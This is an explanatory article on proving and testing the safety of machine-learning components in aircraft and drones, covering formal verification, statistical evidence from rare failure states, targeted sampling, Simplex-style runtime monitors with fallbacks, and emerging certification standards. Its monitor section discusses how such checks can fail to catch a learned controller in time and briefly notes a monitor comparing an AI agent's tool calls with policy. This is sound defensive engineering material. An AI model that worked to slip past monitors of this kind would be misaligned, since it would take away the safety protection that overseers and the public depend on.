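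### Why "behaves sensibly in an emergency" is hard to prove

A verifier needs the emergency defined as a set of numerical inputs. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can define "intruder ahead" as a range of distances and angles. But for camera images, nobody can specify every combination of pixel values that shows a blocked runway in fog.

Researchers therefore prove a related property that they can define. In MetaRoom, a set of competition problems, a network must still recognise an object after the camera moves by a distance of the order of 0.00001 metres. In another set, one network generates an image of a road scene from five numbers, including the distance to the vehicle ahead, and a second network must estimate that distance correctly. The proof covers every image that the first network can generate from numbers within given ranges, but a real camera may capture an image that is not among them.

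Text has the same problem. The safeNLP set includes a classifier for detecting medical questions and another for detecting people asking whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, converted them all into points with 30 coordinates and drew the smallest box containing them. The classifier must classify every point in the box correctly. The leading tools solved all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 properties and refuting 662. However, a counterexample may be a point that matches no real sentence, and a frightened person may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box.

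"Sensibly" is as hard to define as "emergency". A single turn advisory may be reasonable while a series of them leads to a collision, so the property has to cover the aircraft's movement as well as the network's output. Some tools can check such a property by combining the network with equations for the vehicle's motion, but only over a limited time and assuming the equations are accurate. A team can also write several narrower properties, such as never advising a turn towards the intruder. This is often worthwhile, but someone still has to judge whether those properties together amount to sensible behaviour.

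### What a million runs say about a rare state

When nobody can state the property formally, the remaining evidence is statistical. Suppose a rare state, such as a sensor failing during a steep descent, occurs on average once in 100,000 runs. A million ordinary runs will reach it about 10 times, though anything from 4 to 17 would be unsurprising.

Suppose also that the component handles all ten correctly. If its true failure rate in that state is p, the chance of ten successes is (1 − p)^10. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

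p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

So the component could still fail in about one emergency out of four. A million runs without a failure show, at the same confidence, that at most about three runs in a million fail. This overall figure doesn't reflect the risk in emergencies, because nearly all of those million runs were ordinary.

| Successes in the rare state, with no failures | Failure rate not ruled out | Ordinary runs needed, on average |
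|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 million |
| 59 | 5% | 5.9 million |
| 299 | 1% | 30 million |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 300 million |

These figures assume that the emergencies are independent, so ten successes in nearly identical descents are weaker evidence than ten in different ones. The count also starts again whenever the team retrains the network, since even a small change in the weights can alter its behaviour on any input.

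### Targeted sampling

Targeted sampling creates the rare state on purpose, just as a tester might delete a file to test an error handler. If a simulator can start every run with the failed sensor, 299 runs provide the evidence that would otherwise take 30 million.

To convert the results into an overall failure rate, the tester has to correct for having made the state too common. Each failure counts with the weight

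(probability in real use) ÷ (probability in the test)

Suppose that half of 10,000 simulated runs contain the rare state and that 50 of those fail. The weight is 0.00001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated rate in real use is 50 × 0.00002 ÷ 10,000, which is one failure in ten million runs.

The method relies on knowing how common the state is. If sensors fail ten times as often as the team believes, the true rate is ten times the estimate. The method also assumes that simulated emergencies vary as real ones do. A simulated sensor might always drop to zero, while real ones drift or freeze. A state that nobody thought to simulate gets no extra runs, as with a failure missing from a fault injection list.

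Testers can also use a search program to look for failures by steering each simulation towards the worst outcome so far. This is a good way to discover faults, but the share of runs that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate, because the search favours bad outcomes.

### A conventional monitor and fallback

A team can limit the harm a learned component can do instead of establishing that it is safe. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly. A runtime monitor lets the complex controller act as long as the simple one could still recover from the result, and switches to the simple one before recovery becomes impossible.

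ASTM International, a standards organisation, applied this idea to aircraft in F3269, which it first issued in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. In this approach, known as run-time assurance, the safety case depends mainly on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, so the learned component needs less evidence of its own.

The difficulty is switching to the fallback in time. Suppose a neural network flies a drone at 20 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area, and the fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres. If checking and switching take 0.4 seconds, the drone travels another 8 metres, and an allowance for position error adds 3. The monitor would therefore seem to need to trigger the switch 51 metres from the edge.

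But the network might accelerate during those 0.4 seconds. At 5 metres per second squared, the drone would cover 8.4 metres and reach 22 metres per second, and would then need 48.4 metres to stop. With the same allowance, the limit becomes 59.8 metres. A monitor designed for steady flight would switch almost nine metres too late if the network accelerated like this, which is the kind of behaviour the monitor is meant to guard against.

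The switch itself is ordinary code:

```
if distance <= 60 or not position_valid:
    brake()
else:
    follow_network()
```

Three tests achieve MC/DC: one far from the edge with a valid position, one close to the edge with a valid position, and one far from the edge with an invalid position. Unlike the network's coverage, this figure measures coverage of logic designed to prevent an accident. But tests at 20 and 200 metres would achieve MC/DC even if the limit were wrongly set to 51 metres, so the team also has to test at 60 metres and verify the calculation behind that number.

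The switch and the fallback are also rare branches. If the network flies well, they may not run for months, and they can fail like the generators at the British data centre, which never received a signal to start. But a team can make them run as often as it likes by feeding the monitor false positions or replacing the network with one that flies straight at the boundary.

The benefit of a monitor and fallback is easy to calculate if their failures are independent of the network's. If a rare state occurs once in 100,000 runs, the network fails in 26% of those runs, and the monitor and fallback succeed in 99% of the cases where the network fails, about 2.6 runs in 100 million end in failure. But fog could degrade the network's camera and the monitor's sensor at the same time, so the failures would not be independent. The monitor therefore needs a separate source of information, which is hard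 to provide when the network is used to detect something that no simpler device can.

A monitor also needs a rule that it can evaluate. It can compare a position with a boundary, and SOTERIA's monitor could compare tool calls with an airline's policy, but no simple program can check whether a language model's medical advice is sound. The fallback has to be safe as well. A drone can stop and hover, but an aeroplane cannot safely stop in flight.

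### Aviation guidance on machine learning

*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains that in machine learning, developers infer the function from data instead of coding it from requirements. This breaks DO-178C's link between code and requirements, because an assessor can't trace a particular weight to the requirement it serves.

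SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aerospace industry, formed a joint committee on the problem in 2019. Its initial report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), compared existing standards with how developers build machine learning systems. According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the committee concluded that those standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems.

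The committee is now writing a standard, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from that month gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A team that starts work before publication can follow the draft, but it should agree its approach with the regulator first.

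EASA has gone furthest in describing what could take the place of structural coverage. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning calls the approach learning assurance. It concentrates on the data, the training process and the behaviour of the finished model. In November 2025 the agency put more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI out for consultation. The main questions correspond roughly to those in DO-178C:

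| DO-178C asks | Learning assurance asks |
|---|---|
| Do the requirements cover every input condition? | Has the team defined all the conditions in which the component will operate? |
| Does each piece of code trace to a requirement? | Do the data represent those conditions completely and in the right proportions? |
| Which code did the tests miss? | Which conditions do the test data miss, and how well will performance carry over to new data? |
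| Does the object code match the source? | Does the model on the aircraft behave like the one the team trained? |

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is less specific and does not name a measure to replace MC/DC. It separates systems whose behaviour is fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and it favours introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is low.

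Covering the operating conditions is a more meaningful goal than covering units, but there are again too many cases to test each one thoroughly. If a component has five inputs and the team divides each into ten bands, there are 100,000 combinations. A million test cases spread evenly would put ten in each, and even if all ten succeeded, the failure rate in that combination could still be 26%. With 20 inputs there would be 10^20 combinations, most of them with no tests. The team has to decide which combinations are dangerous enough to need thousands of tests, a formal proof or a monitor, and an assessor should ask for the reasons.

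DO-178C continues to apply to the conventional code around the network, including the loop that multiplies the weights.
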